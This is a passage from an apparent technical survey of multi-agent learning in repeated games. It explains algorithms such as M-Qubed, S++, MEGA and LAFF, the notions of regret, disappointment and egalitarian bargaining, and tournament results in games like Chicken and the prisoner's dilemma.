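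In another set of tournaments, the more points an algorithm earned, the more copies of it appeared in the next generation. M-Qubed took over the whole population in random games of conflicting interest. In random games of pure conflict, it did well at first but had died out by about the thousandth generation. Once the weaker algorithms had gone, it kept meeting strong opponents and losing points while looking for a compromise, with no gain in return.

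Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, independently tested the 2005 version of M-Qubed against eleven other players, including Bully. They used random games with three moves each and matches of 100,000 rounds, and repeatedly eliminated the weakest player until one was left. M-Qubed won and Bully came seventh. But M-Qubed did worse in shorter matches, and it ranked lower in games with five or more moves, even when matches lasted a million rounds.

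Bouzy and Métivier attribute this to the number of situations M-Qubed has to learn about. With a memory of one round, it has eight values to estimate when each player has two moves, 125 when each has five, and 1,000 when each has ten.

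## How does a player choose among many teachers and followers?

M-Qubed has to learn a value for every move in every situation it remembers, which takes thousands of rounds. A player can learn faster if it starts with a set of complete strategies, some teachers and some followers, and only has to find out which one works against the current opponent. Computer scientists call these strategies experts, and they call a program that chooses among them an expert algorithm.

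In *Learning in Real-Time in Repeated Games Using Experts*, Crandall wanted such a program to play well within tens of moves. Crandall (2014) then described the method in full and tested it in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*. Crandall's later work used a version called S++. For each opponent it is likely to meet, S++ needs only one expert that does well, so no single expert has to suit every opponent, but S++ does have to find the right one.

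### From a payoff table to twelve experts

S++ begins with both players' payoffs, which it must know at least roughly. It lists the target solutions that meet three conditions:

- The target is a single pair of moves or a cycle of two pairs.
- It gives each player at least its security level.
- A threat can make it the opponent's best response.

Crandall left out longer cycles because many opponents would not recognise one within tens of rounds.

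Crandall's prisoner's dilemma divides the earlier payoffs by five, so a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Six targets meet the conditions:

| Target solution | Player's average | Opponent's average | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent always cooperates, and the player defects every other round | 0.8 | 0.3 | Follower |
| Both always cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 | Teacher and follower |
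| They take turns defecting alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | Teacher and follower |
| They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 0.4 | 0.4 | Teacher and follower |
| The player always cooperates, and the opponent defects every other round | 0.3 | 0.8 | Follower |
| Both always defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | Teacher and follower |

Each of the four teachers plays its part in its target, keeps a guilt account similar to SPaM's, and punishes as harshly as Godfather. The two lopsided targets have no teacher because complying would not be the best response for an opponent that remembers only the last round.

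Each of the six targets has a follower, which plays its part in the target whatever the opponent does. Following is the right reply to a teacher with that target, even an unfair one. For example, if a teacher insists on defecting every other round, a player gets 0.3 by going along with it, compared with 0.2 from mutual defection.

Two more followers complete the set of twelve. One predicts the opponent's next move from what the opponent did after the same outcome in the past, and plays the best response. The other plays the maximin strategy.

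Larger games can have many targets. In 50 random games with five moves for each player, Crandall found between 18 and 187 targets per game.

### Potential and aspiration

S++ gives each expert a potential, which is the average payoff that the expert could reasonably earn. It starts with the experts that have the highest potential, because trying every expert in turn would take too long. A teacher's potential is the payoff it would get if the opponent complied, so the teacher of mutual cooperation has a potential of 0.6. A follower's potential is its target's payoff while the opponent's recent moves fit a teacher with that target, and zero otherwise. The best-response learner's potential is its expected payoff under its current predictions, and the maximin expert's is the security level.

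S++ also keeps an aspiration level, which is the payoff it currently holds out for. An expert is eligible only if its potential is at least as high as the aspiration. The aspiration starts at the highest potential of any expert and then moves towards what S++ actually earns. After following an expert for $\tau$ rounds with an average payoff of $\bar r$, S++ updates the aspiration $\alpha$ by

$$\alpha_t=\lambda^{\tau}\alpha_{t-\tau}+(1-\lambda^{\tau})\,\bar r.$$

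Crandall set $\lambda$ to 0.99, so the aspiration moves 1% of the way towards the latest payoff in each round.

Suppose S++ starts with an aspiration of 0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, but the opponent keeps defecting and S++ earns 0.2 a round. After $n$ rounds, its aspiration is $0.2+0.6\times0.99^n$. It falls to 0.6 after about 40 rounds, when the teacher of mutual cooperation becomes eligible. The follower that accepts the opponent's unfair terms becomes eligible after about 178 rounds, when the aspiration reaches 0.3. If payoffs improve, the aspiration rises again and the experts that aim for lower payoffs become ineligible.

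Sometimes no expert qualifies. In this example, the only target worth 0.8 requires the opponent to cooperate in every round, so the potential of that target's follower drops to zero when the opponent's defections show that it isn't keeping to the target. S++ then uses the best-response learner until its aspiration falls far enough for another expert to qualify.

When several experts are eligible, S++ chooses among them using the rule of an older algorithm called S. It picks one at random and follows it until some pair of moves occurs for the second time. If the average payoff $\bar r$ over those $n$ rounds is at least the aspiration $\alpha$, it keeps the expert. Otherwise, it keeps the expert with probability $(\bar r/\alpha)^n$ and picks again at random the rest of the time. With an aspiration of 0.6, the chance of keeping an expert is one-third after one round at 0.2 and about 92% after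 one round at 0.55.

Crandall added an exception because in some cases S never found the best reply to an opponent that moved at random. If the best-response learner is eligible and has earned at least as much as every other eligible expert, S++ uses it instead of choosing an expert at random.

Crandall proved that, in one version of this method, either the best expert eventually becomes eligible for good or the player's long-run average payoff reaches that expert's potential anyway. That version never underestimates an expert's potential, and its eligibility threshold is the lowest aspiration so far. The proof doesn't cover the S++ that Crandall tested, because it used estimated potentials and the current aspiration as its threshold, although Crandall saw similar results with both thresholds.

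### What the safety rule leaves unprotected

S++ has the same kind of limit on total losses as M-Qubed, with a tolerance of 100 points.

This limit is too loose to protect a player in a prisoner's dilemma match of a few hundred rounds. The security level there is 0.2 a round, so even a player that earned nothing would need 500 rounds to fall 100 points behind it, and a player earning 0.1 a round would need 1,000.

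Like M-Qubed's limit, the rule does not stop a bully. In Crandall's version of Chicken, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.84 and a crash gives each player 0. If only one player gives way, that player gets 0.33, its security level, and the other gets 1. A player who always gives way therefore gets at least its security level and never triggers the rule.

### Regret and disappointment

One way to judge an expert algorithm's choices is to compare its payoff with what its best expert would have earned. Ordinary regret makes this comparison with the opponent's moves held fixed, so steady defection against tit-for-tat appears optimal. Crandall illustrated the problem numerically with a 20-round match in which the player has two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

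| Player's choice | Average payoff | Average regret | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |

The defector's average of 0.24 comes from getting 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 19.

Disappointment avoids the problem by asking how the opponent would have behaved if the player had followed another expert from the start:

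$$D_T=\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\big(\phi,b_t(\phi)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t.$$

Here $b_t(\phi)$ is how the opponent would have behaved in round $t$ if the player had always followed expert $\phi$, $u$ is the payoff the expert would then have earned, and $r_t$ is the payoff the player actually received. The first sum doesn't depend on what the player did. Against a given opponent, a higher payoff therefore always means lower disappointment, which isn't true of regret. When Crandall matched six learning algorithms against S in the prisoner's dilemma, those with higher regret earned substantially more.

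Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, had already defined policy regret, a measure similar to disappointment. Policy regret compares a program with the best of a set of fixed sequences of moves, usually the same move in every round, whereas disappointment also allows comparison with experts that react and learn. They pointed out that a program can keep its ordinary regret low by making its alternatives look bad. Suppose one move always provokes the opponent into making every option equally bad in the next round. A program that repeats this move has almost no ordinary regret, because no other move would have done better in any round after the first.

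Sometimes no player can do well on both policy regret and ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the payoff depends on the player's previous two moves. If those were the same, repeating the move earns 1/2 and switching earns 1. If they were different, every move earns 0. The best plan is never to switch, which earns 1/2 a round. But this plan has an ordinary regret of 1/2 a round, because switching would have earned 1 in any round.

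They also proved that this conflict disappears if both players use low-regret algorithms whose choices depend little on the last few rounds. In that case, low ordinary regret implies low policy regret. This result is little help to a teacher, though. Two such players can defect throughout the prisoner's dilemma and have no policy regret, because the benchmark includes only the opponent's reactions to recent moves, which are slight here, and excludes anything the opponent would learn more slowly.

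Newer definitions of policy regret allow stronger benchmarks. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares the player with fixed policies that can react to what has happened, which brings policy regret closer to disappointment. Liu and colleagues also let the benchmark strategy change slowly during the match.

A player can't calculate disappointment during a match, because it doesn't know how the opponent would have responded to an expert it didn't follow. S++ relies on potentials and aspirations instead. No algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against every possible opponent, so Crandall aimed for low disappointment against a broad range of published algorithms.

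### Tests against twelve opponents

Crandall first tested four existing expert algorithms, Exp3, UCB1, EEE and S, in ten games. In each game, each algorithm played 50 trials against each of twelve opponents: four fixed strategies, four learners, and the four expert algorithms themselves. The fixed strategies included Godfather and Bully. Bully here meant the teacher with the most profitable target on its list, so in the prisoner's dilemma it demanded mutual cooperation instead of always defecting.

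Over the first 1,000 rounds, S usually had the lowest disappointment of the four and Exp3 the highest. All four struggled against the learners, with average disappointment rising quickly over the first 50 to 200 rounds and then falling only slowly or levelling off.

Crandall then restricted each algorithm to the eligible experts and added the overrides, which turned S into S++ and the others into Exp3++, UCB++ and EEE++. After 1,000 rounds, all four new versions had an average disappointment below 0.05 in games where payoffs ran from 0 to 1, substantially lower than the originals' average. The gains were largest against the learners and the other expert algorithms. After 50,000 rounds, the new versions still had higher average payoffs than the originals.

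High aspirations can lower a player's payoffs against a bully, however. EEE++ did worse against Bully over the first 100 rounds than plain EEE. In some games, the experts that do best against Bully have low potentials, so they aren't eligible until the aspiration has fallen a long way. If a player in Chicken starts with an aspiration of 1 and crashes in every round, its aspiration takes about 110 rounds to fall to 0.33, the payoff it can get by giving way. Crandall reported this delay for EEE++, but it can also happen to S++, which filters its experts in the same way.

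### When players misjudge each other's payoffs

The twelve-opponent test used well-known games, and all players knew both sides' payoffs. Crandall also ran round-robin tournaments on 50 random games with three moves per player. S++ and EEE++ played M-Qubed, Godfather, Bully, a simple best-response learner, and two versions of Manipulator. Each match lasted 50,000 rounds.

When payoffs were accurate, Godfather and the Manipulator that begins with Godfather had the highest average payoff over the first 100 rounds, though Godfather's lead over S++ was not statistically significant (p = 0.194). By round 1,000, S++ and EEE++ were ahead of all six rivals. Over the last 1,000 rounds, they matched M-Qubed, which had the best long-run record in earlier studies.

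In two further tournaments, Crandall added random errors to the players' estimates of the opponent's payoffs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in one tournament and 0.30 in the other. The payoffs of Godfather, Bully and both Manipulators fell substantially, while those of S++ and EEE++ fell only slightly. As a result, S++ and EEE++ did best in the early rounds and still did about as well as M-Qubed at the end.

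A player that computes a single target from mistaken payoffs may spend the whole teaching period demanding something the opponent has no reason to give. Manipulator has one target and switches to its best-response learner when teaching falls short. S++ has several targets and can return to any of them, so one bad target does less damage. Crandall concluded that a player should evaluate its strategies side by side instead of working through them in a fixed order.

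That conclusion depends partly on how Crandall built the Manipulators. They taught for 150 rounds, and the learner they switched to remembered only one round. Powers and Shoham's original version explored longer histories and had a more elaborate teacher. The tournament therefore tests the fixed order more fairly than it tests the strongest form of Manipulator.

### Why fewer switches help

An expert algorithm that tries all twelve experts in quick succession looks erratic to its opponent. It may punish one defection, reward the next, and then follow a different target, so an opponent that is trying to learn has no stable behavior to learn from. Restricting the choice to a few ambitious experts makes the player more predictable, and Crandall credits this for the quick compromises with learners.

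Crandall checked that the overrides were not responsible. In many matches they never came into play, and removing them usually raised the worst-case disappointment only a little. But the filter also keeps the player from wasting rounds on unpromising experts, and the tests don't separate this benefit from the benefit of being easier to predict.

An expert may need a long trial before its value is clear. When Crandall had individual experts play S in Chicken, the one with the highest average payoff after 100 rounds was not the best after 1,000. The expert that was best after 1,000 rounds did well only once S had learned to accept its terms, so an algorithm that judged it early would have dropped it.

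Switching often can also mislead the player about the opponent. Suppose a learner chooses each move against tit-for-tat by tossing a coin. Half the times it cooperates, tit-for-tat is punishing its previous defection, so cooperation appears to pay 0.3 on average. Tit-for-tat cooperates half the times the learner defects, so defection appears to pay 0.6. But if the learner holds each choice for two rounds, cooperation averages 0.45 and defection 0.4. If it holds each choice for ten rounds, the averages are 0.57 and 0.24.

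Arora, Dekel and Tewari turned this into a general method. Their program takes any low-regret algorithm, repeats each move it chooses for a block of rounds, and gives the algorithm only the block's average payoff. If the block is longer than the opponent's memory, the previous block's move affects only the first rounds of the new one. The resulting program has low policy regret even if the original algorithm didn't.

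This slows learning, because the same match contains fewer blocks. If the original algorithm's total regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, the guarantee for total policy regret grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. Leaving out constants, the two quantities are 1,000 and 10,000 after a million rounds. The method still compares the player with someone who repeats one move forever, so it can find steady cooperation but not a pattern of taking turns.

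### Games with many steps in each round

In a repeated stochastic game, each round is a sequence of decisions, and what the players do at one step affects what they can do next, so the number of possible strategies is enormous. Crandall had adapted simpler algorithms to such games in *Just Add Pepper* by running a separate learner for each situation within the round. In *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (2015), he introduces MEGA, in which the player instead chooses one expert at the start of each round and follows it to the end. This reduces the game to a choice among a handful of experts.

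One of the test games shows why teaching is worthwhile. Two households share a limited supply of electricity and choose which tasks to run during the day. Each has one big task that it can run only if the other holds back. The second household can gain 5.7 points from a small task in the evening, but this prevents the first from running its big task, worth 20.2. The first household can retaliate the next morning by using the electricity that the second needs for its big task, worth 22.2. A learner that ignores earlier days can't connect the two events, and pairs of such learners left both big tasks undone.

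MEGA computes its targets as if one planner controlled both players and maximised a weighted sum of their payoffs. Different weights divide the gains differently. In the electricity game, one set of weights gives the players 11.3 and 40.0, and another gives them 36.8 and 32.7. Alternating between the two gives averages of 24.05 and 36.35.

MEGA then creates up to five teachers. One aims for the egalitarian point. Two aim for the best result each player can get while the other receives its security level. The last two aim for solutions far from those already chosen. The teachers punish only deviations that substantially lower their own payoffs, because outcomes may involve chance and excessive punishment could start a feud.

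Some opponents won't connect a punishment with their earlier actions. For them, Crandall added a "preventative" expert called Bouncer. It tries to predict the opponent's next move and chooses its own to minimize the difference between the two players' payoffs, even if that lowers its own payoff. This is meant to make a deviation unprofitable as it happens, so that no later punishment is needed. Brafman and Tennenholtz's teacher used similar timing on its memoryless student, but had an exact model of the student.

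Crandall compared ten algorithms in the electricity game, a multi-step prisoner's dilemma, and a game in which players take turns picking coloured blocks. Each match lasted 500 rounds, and each pairing had 25 trials. The table shows the average payoff per round for seven of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Electricity | Prisoner's dilemma | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ choosing among MEGA's experts | 24.43 | 11.90 | 23.21 |
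| Exp3 choosing among the same experts | 19.35 | 9.63 | 17.68 |
| Regret-minimising algorithm (CFR) | 21.19 | 9.75 | 20.83 |
| Best-response learner | 20.95 | 8.52 | 19.46 |
| Egalitarian teacher that never adapts | 19.35 | 10.07 | 15.98 |
| Bully | 12.08 | 9.30 | 17.60 |
| Bouncer | 9.53 | 10.82 | 10.99 |

S++ came first in all three games. Exp3 had the same experts to choose from and did much worse, so a good set of experts isn't enough. In the electricity game, Exp3 was still spreading its choices across many experts after 500 rounds, while S++ mostly used the best-response learner and the egalitarian teacher. Bouncer on its own came second in the prisoner's dilemma and last in the electricity game, which suggests that it works better as one option among several than as a complete strategy.

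CFR earned more than S++ over the first 50 rounds because the short-sighted solutions it finds are easy to establish. Cooperation took longer to establish but gave higher payoffs afterwards. The egalitarian teacher did slightly better than S++ when each played a copy of itself, averaging 33.3 compared with 32.2 in the electricity game, but it was weak against opponents that didn't cooperate.

Crandall also simulated populations in which the more successful algorithms became more common. Non-adaptive egalitarian teachers and CFR did well when matches were short, and S++ became the most common algorithm when matches were long.

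### Learning how to choose

S++ chooses an expert using a hand-written rule. Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, instead used practice matches to train a neural network to make the choice. They used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the values that ordinary Q-learning stores in a table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the network chose among three strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, and a strategy similar to tit-for-tat. It practiced with S++ and two other algorithms that chose among the same three strategies.

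They compared two ways of practising. In the usual way, the network mostly picks the strategy that currently looks best and makes a random choice 10% of the time at first, then less and less often. It can settle on one strategy early and see too little of the others to switch. In the alternative, REGAETune, the network chooses entirely at random in the first phase and learns from the results. In the second phase, it always picks the strategy that looks best and then learns again.

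Pedersen and Crandall scored each trained network on how well it dealt with both hostile and cooperative partners:

$$S_{\text{comp}}=1-\frac{U_d^*-U_d}{U_d^*-U_{\min}},\qquad S_{\text{coop}}=1-\frac{U_c^*-U_c}{U_c^*-v}.$$

$U_d$ is the network's average payoff with hostile partners, $U_d^*$ is the most it could have earned with them, and $U_{\min}$ is the lowest payoff possible. $U_c$ is its average payoff with cooperative partners, $U_c^*$ is the payoff when everyone cooperates, and $v$ is the security level. The adaptability score is the lower of $S_{\text{comp}}$ and $S_{\text{coop}}$, so a network can't get a high score by always defecting or always cooperating.

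In the prisoner's dilemma, the hostile partner always defected, and the cooperative partners were tit-for-tat and a copy of the network. Some networks received only the last round's moves and payoffs, while others received checks on whether each strategy's assumptions currently held. The averages were as follows.

| Practice method | Inputs | Competitive | Cooperative | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
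| Usual | Moves and payoffs | 0.967 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| Usual | Checks | 0.717 | 0.286 | 0.051 |
| REGAETune | Moves and payoffs | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.294 |
| REGAETune | Checks | 0.726 | 0.640 | 0.517 |

(The adaptability average can be lower than both of the others because Pedersen and Crandall took the lower score for each network before averaging.)

The networks trained the usual way hardly adapted. In a game where three hunters could each catch a hare alone or catch a stag together, 41 of 90 such networks went for the hare and the other 49 for the stag, whatever their partners did. Across this game, the prisoner's dilemma and a ten-player game of giving and stealing, the average adaptability score was 0.188 with the usual training and 0.418 with REGAETune.

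The type of network seemed to matter less. Pedersen and Crandall (2023) had introduced a simpler program in *AlegAATr the Bandit*, which in the new tests chose strategies by looking up the most similar past situations. After REGAETune practice, this program averaged 0.413, almost the same as the 0.418 of the networks that used the same checks. The checks take work to write, and Pedersen and Crandall (2025) explore generating their results automatically in *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning*.

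In the prisoner's dilemma, even the best of these networks did worse than tit-for-tat would, although tit-for-tat needs no practice. Over the 30 rounds of a test match, tit-for-tat would lose only the first round to the constant defector and cooperate fully with the other partners, for an adaptability score of about 0.97. The networks had a similar strategy available from the start and would have done better by always using it. Pedersen and Crandall used S++ only as a practice partner, so their tests don't show whether a learned choice is better than S++'s hand-written rule.

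## Can a player fall back on following without rewarding bullies?

Crandall's S++ lowers its aspiration when an opponent refuses to compromise, and can end up accepting an unfair target. An opponent who knows this has a reason to refuse. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, illustrate the problem with their own version of Chicken. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

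| | Column yields | Column holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Row holds firm | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If Column knows that Row will learn the best response, Column can hold firm in every round. Row then learns to yield and gets 0.25 a round, while Column gets 1. The players would average 0.625 each if they took turns yielding, but Column has no reason to agree to that.

DiGiovanni and Tewari propose an expert algorithm called LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), which follows an opponent only if doing so gives it a high enough payoff. Otherwise, it keeps playing its part in a fair split, even if the opponent never plays the other part, so that nobody gains by using a bullying strategy against it.

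### A fair share that a threat can enforce

LAFF measures fairness by the egalitarian bargaining solution, which is the economists' name for the egalitarian point that Littman used. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' average payoffs and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their security levels, the solution is

$$\arg\max_{(u_1,u_2)}\ \min\{u_1-v_1,\ u_2-v_2\}.$$

The players can use any mixture of pairs of moves that gives each of them at least their security level. In Chicken, each player's security level is 0.25. Taking turns yielding gives each player 0.375 more than that, while both yielding every round gives each 0.25 more.

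Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (*Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, 2019) showed that the mixture never needs more than two pairs of moves, so a program can find the solution by trying every combination of two pairs. They also gave a prisoner's dilemma in which maximising the players' total payoff would leave one of them with 0.1 a round. That player could guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting, so no threat could make it accept 0.1. The egalitarian solution gives each player just over 0.92.

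LAFF and its opponent coordinate using a public random signal, such as a coin toss before each round. In Chicken, Row could yield on heads and Column on tails.

LAFF must also be able to enforce its target. Its punishments have a limited length because it remembers only the last $K$ rounds. Let $r$ be the most that the opponent can gain in one round by deviating, and let $\epsilon$ be a small safety margin. DiGiovanni and Tewari call a target enforceable if

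$$K u_2 \ge K v_2 + r + \epsilon.$$

This is the earlier rule for punishment length, with the margin added. In the prisoner's dilemma, two rounds are again enough. In Chicken, a player who breaks the turn-taking pattern loses at least 0.25 immediately, so the target needs no punishment.

### Which opponents count as bullies

The user of LAFF chooses a fairness threshold $V$, the lowest average payoff that LAFF should accept as a follower. DiGiovanni and Tewari set $V$ to LAFF's share of the enforceable egalitarian solution. Their definition of exploitation covers opponents whose moves depend on the last $K$ rounds by a rule that never changes. Such an opponent is exploitative if it meets two conditions:

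- LAFF's best response to it would earn clearly less than $V$.
- It would earn more than its own fair share if LAFF simply protected its security level.

An algorithm is non-exploitable if no opponent of this kind can average more than its fair share over a long match. More precisely, for any $c>0$, the opponent's total payoff must fall short of what it would earn by averaging $c$ above its fair share, and this shortfall must grow in proportion to the length of the match.

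Three opponents in Chicken show what this requires when $V$ is 0.625. The first always holds firm. LAFF's best response is to yield, which earns LAFF only 0.25 and the opponent 1, so LAFF should refuse to follow. The second copies LAFF's previous move. LAFF can average 0.625 by alternating with it, so LAFF should follow. The third plays the best response to LAFF's past moves, so it will yield if LAFF keeps holding firm. LAFF should do so and earn 1 a round.

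LAFF will therefore bully an opponent that lets itself be bullied. The "fairly" in its name refers to the terms on which it follows.

### Four experts in a fixed order

LAFF has four experts, two of which change course if they detect a bully:

| Expert | What it does | When it changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional follower | Learns the best response with a form of Q-learning | If its average is clearly below $V$, it plays as the egalitarian teacher |
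| Bully teacher | Enforces the target that pays LAFF most | Never |
| Egalitarian teacher | Enforces the egalitarian solution with the shortest punishment that is long enough | Never |
| Conditional maximin | Protects the security level | If the opponent is getting more than its fair share, it plays as the egalitarian teacher for the rest of the match |

Like Manipulator, LAFF tries its strategies one after another, in the order follower, Bully teacher, follower, egalitarian teacher, follower, maximin. The first two must earn the payoff of the Bully target (1 in Chicken), the next two LAFF's fair share (0.625), and the third attempt at following its security level (0.25). LAFF tries following three times because the best response to a fixed opponent could be worth more than the Bully target, less than the fair share, or something in between.

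After each block of rounds, LAFF compares the current expert's average with its target. It allows for a shortfall due to bad luck or a slow-learning opponent, and this allowance shrinks as the record gets longer. If the average falls short by more than the allowance, LAFF moves to the next expert and never goes back.

Here is what these rules imply for a long match of Chicken against a permanent bully:

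1. The follower learns to yield, but this can't earn it more than 0.25. It detects the exploitation and starts taking turns, yielding in half the rounds whatever the bully does. It does the same whenever LAFF returns to it.
2. Taking turns with a bully earns 0.125 a round, far below the target of 1, so LAFF tries the Bully teacher. Both players now hold firm and get 0.
3. The second follower, the egalitarian teacher and the third follower all take turns, earn 0.125, and miss their targets.
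4. The maximin expert yields. The bully now gets 1, well above its fair share of 0.625, so the expert goes back to taking turns until the match ends.

S++ lowers its demands in much the same way, but at the end it would accept 0.25 from this opponent.

### What the theorem guarantees

The first half of DiGiovanni and Tewari's main theorem concerns adaptability. LAFF aims at a different benchmark for each class of opponent:

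| Opponent | Conditions | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on recent rounds, makes every move with some probability, and allows a best response worth at least $V$ | The payoff of the best response |
| Follower | Learns the best response once LAFF's strategy stops changing, and accepts either any enforceable target or only its fair share or better | The Bully target or LAFF's fair share, respectively |
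| Adversarial | May behave in any way, as long as LAFF's maximin strategy holds it clearly below its fair share | LAFF's security level |

With high probability, LAFF's total shortfall from the relevant benchmark grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. The bound on the shortfall per round therefore halves when the match is eight times as long. The bound also increases with the number of situations the follower must tell apart. If each player has two moves, a memory of one round gives 64 situations and a memory of two rounds gives 1,024, because the follower also tracks the public signals.

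DiGiovanni and Tewari set a benchmark for each class in advance. If they used the measure proposed by Liu and colleagues, they would have to work out how each opponent would have responded to a different strategy, which is difficult.

The proof of this half depends on LAFF's targets falling as it moves down its list of experts. If LAFF stays with an early expert, its average reward must be close to a target at least as high as the benchmark. If it moves on, it eventually reaches the expert designed for this type of opponent, which the test is very unlikely to reject because that expert earns close to the benchmark. DiGiovanni and Tewari also show that the follower and maximin experts rarely misclassify an acceptable opponent as a bully.

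The second half of the theorem is that LAFF is non-exploitable, with high probability, whenever the egalitarian solution is enforceable. An opponent facing the egalitarian teacher cannot average more than its fair share, apart from an excess that shrinks towards zero. The Bully teacher limits the opponent at least as tightly, because the egalitarian solution is Pareto efficient, so a target that gives LAFF more must give the opponent less. The other two experts set no such limit on their own, but the proof shows that they detect a bully early enough to leave most of the match for the egalitarian teacher.

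The theorem requires LAFF to know both players' payoffs, and the result on exploitation covers only bullies whose rule never changes. Even a tiny error in the payoffs can greatly change the fair split. Tossou and colleagues give an example with two almost identical estimates of a game. The egalitarian solution gives each player just over 0.5 under the first estimate, but under the second it gives one player 0.5 and the other 1.

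LAFF also gives up part of the safety that Powers and Shoham asked for. It guarantees its security level only against opponents that can't exploit its maximin strategy, and its payoff can stay below that level for as long as a bully keeps bullying. DiGiovanni and Tewari regard this as unavoidable. If an opponent can exploit one of LAFF's experts, LAFF must be able to abandon that expert and lose the guarantee it provided.

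### The price of refusing to yield

In Chicken, LAFF could respond to a permanent bully in three ways:

| LAFF's response | LAFF's average | Bully's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 0.25 | 1 |
| Keep taking turns | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Always hold firm | 0 | 0 |

When LAFF takes turns, it gives up half of what it could have earned. The bully then earns 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would have earned by taking turns too. Holding firm would punish the bully more, but LAFF would earn nothing.

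LAFF could reduce the loss a little by sometimes yielding to the bully. A comment in *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, describes a rule that rejects unfair offers at random, just often enough that a greedier offer earns less on average. In Chicken, this means yielding to the bully with some probability $p$, so the bully averages $p$ and LAFF averages $0.25p$. Bullying is unprofitable as long as $p$ is below 0.625, so LAFF could earn up to about 0.156 without encouraging it, which recovers only a quarter of the loss.

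Whether the price is worth paying depends on how many opponents LAFF can deter. Suppose a fraction $q$ of opponents always hold firm, while the rest do so only if it pays. A known follower gets 0.25 from everyone. LAFF gets 0.125 from the first group and 0.625 from the second, so it does better when

$$0.125q+0.625(1-q)>0.25.$$

This holds when $q$ is below three quarters, so in this game a player should be willing to punish even if most bullies will never change.

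### LAFF against S++ and other rivals

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 symmetric and asymmetric games with different equilibrium structures. Each pair of algorithms played 50 trials of 200,000 rounds. The other algorithms were Bully, S++, Manipulator, M-Qubed, Q-learning, fictitious play and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat.

The table gives payoffs averaged over all the games and both player positions. An algorithm's best response here is whichever of the eight algorithms earned the most against it.

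| Algorithm | Payoff against Bully | Bully's payoff against it | Payoff against a copy of itself | Payoff against its best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.655 | 0.880 | 0.785 | 0.655 |
| S++ | 0.630 | 0.815 | 0.755 | 0.705 |
| M-Qubed | 0.630 | 0.825 | 0.770 | 0.630 |
| Manipulator | 0.625 | 0.800 | 0.735 | 0.625 |
| Fictitious play | 0.595 | 0.745 | 0.615 | 0.610 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 0.575 | 0.715 | 0.775 | 0.640 |
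| LAFF | 0.520 | 0.610 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Bully | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.880 |

Against Bully, LAFF earned 0.11 less than S++ did, and less than every other algorithm except Bully. But Bully also earned much less against LAFF. Someone who expects to meet S++ gains 0.06 by choosing Bully instead of S++, since Bully earns 0.815 against S++ and S++ earns 0.755 against itself. Someone who expects to meet LAFF loses 0.145 by choosing Bully instead of LAFF.

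The last column shows how well each algorithm does when the other player chooses the most profitable reply to it. LAFF came second to Bully, 0.05 ahead of S++. LAFF also earned more than S++ when the two played each other, averaging 0.835 to 0.68.

By the same kind of calculation as in Chicken, these figures imply that LAFF earns more than S++ if less than about 31% of opponents always play Bully and the rest choose the best response. The case for LAFF is therefore weaker across these games than in Chicken alone, because S++ loses less than a pure follower does when others know how it works.

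In most games, LAFF's regret levelled off while Bully's kept growing. But in three games, LAFF's regret grew in proportion to the length of the match, against both Q-learning and the forgiving tit-for-tat. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the rule for changing experts may have been badly set. It depends on quantities a player doesn't know, and they had tuned it on four other games. They also think LAFF may need longer matches to recognise exploitation reliably.

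### Choosing an algorithm as a game

When people send programs to play for them, choosing a program is itself a game. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that two learning algorithms are in a learning equilibrium if neither user could do better by switching to a different algorithm.

This is stricter than requiring the algorithms to reach an equilibrium eventually. Two Q-learners may settle on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which is an equilibrium, even though one of the users would have earned more with tit-for-tat. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) draws this contrast and also requires the algorithms to stay in equilibrium even after they have malfunctioned for a while. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) credits the original idea to Brafman and Tennenholtz and notes that for some classes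 of games no such algorithms may exist.

LAFF was in learning equilibrium with itself in the tournament, meaning that none of the eight algorithms did better against LAFF than LAFF did. A player facing LAFF earned 0.77 as the first player and 0.74 as the second by also choosing LAFF, only slightly more than the 0.76 and 0.72 earned by choosing M-Qubed. DiGiovanni and Tewari say it is unclear how to work out the best response to a program as adaptable as theirs, so an algorithm outside the tournament might do better.

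Bully and Q-learning formed a rival equilibrium, since each is the best reply to the other. Two users who each hope the other will follow may both choose Bully and earn about 0.46. DiGiovanni and Tewari reply that two users might find it easier to agree on LAFF, because they don't have to argue about who leads.

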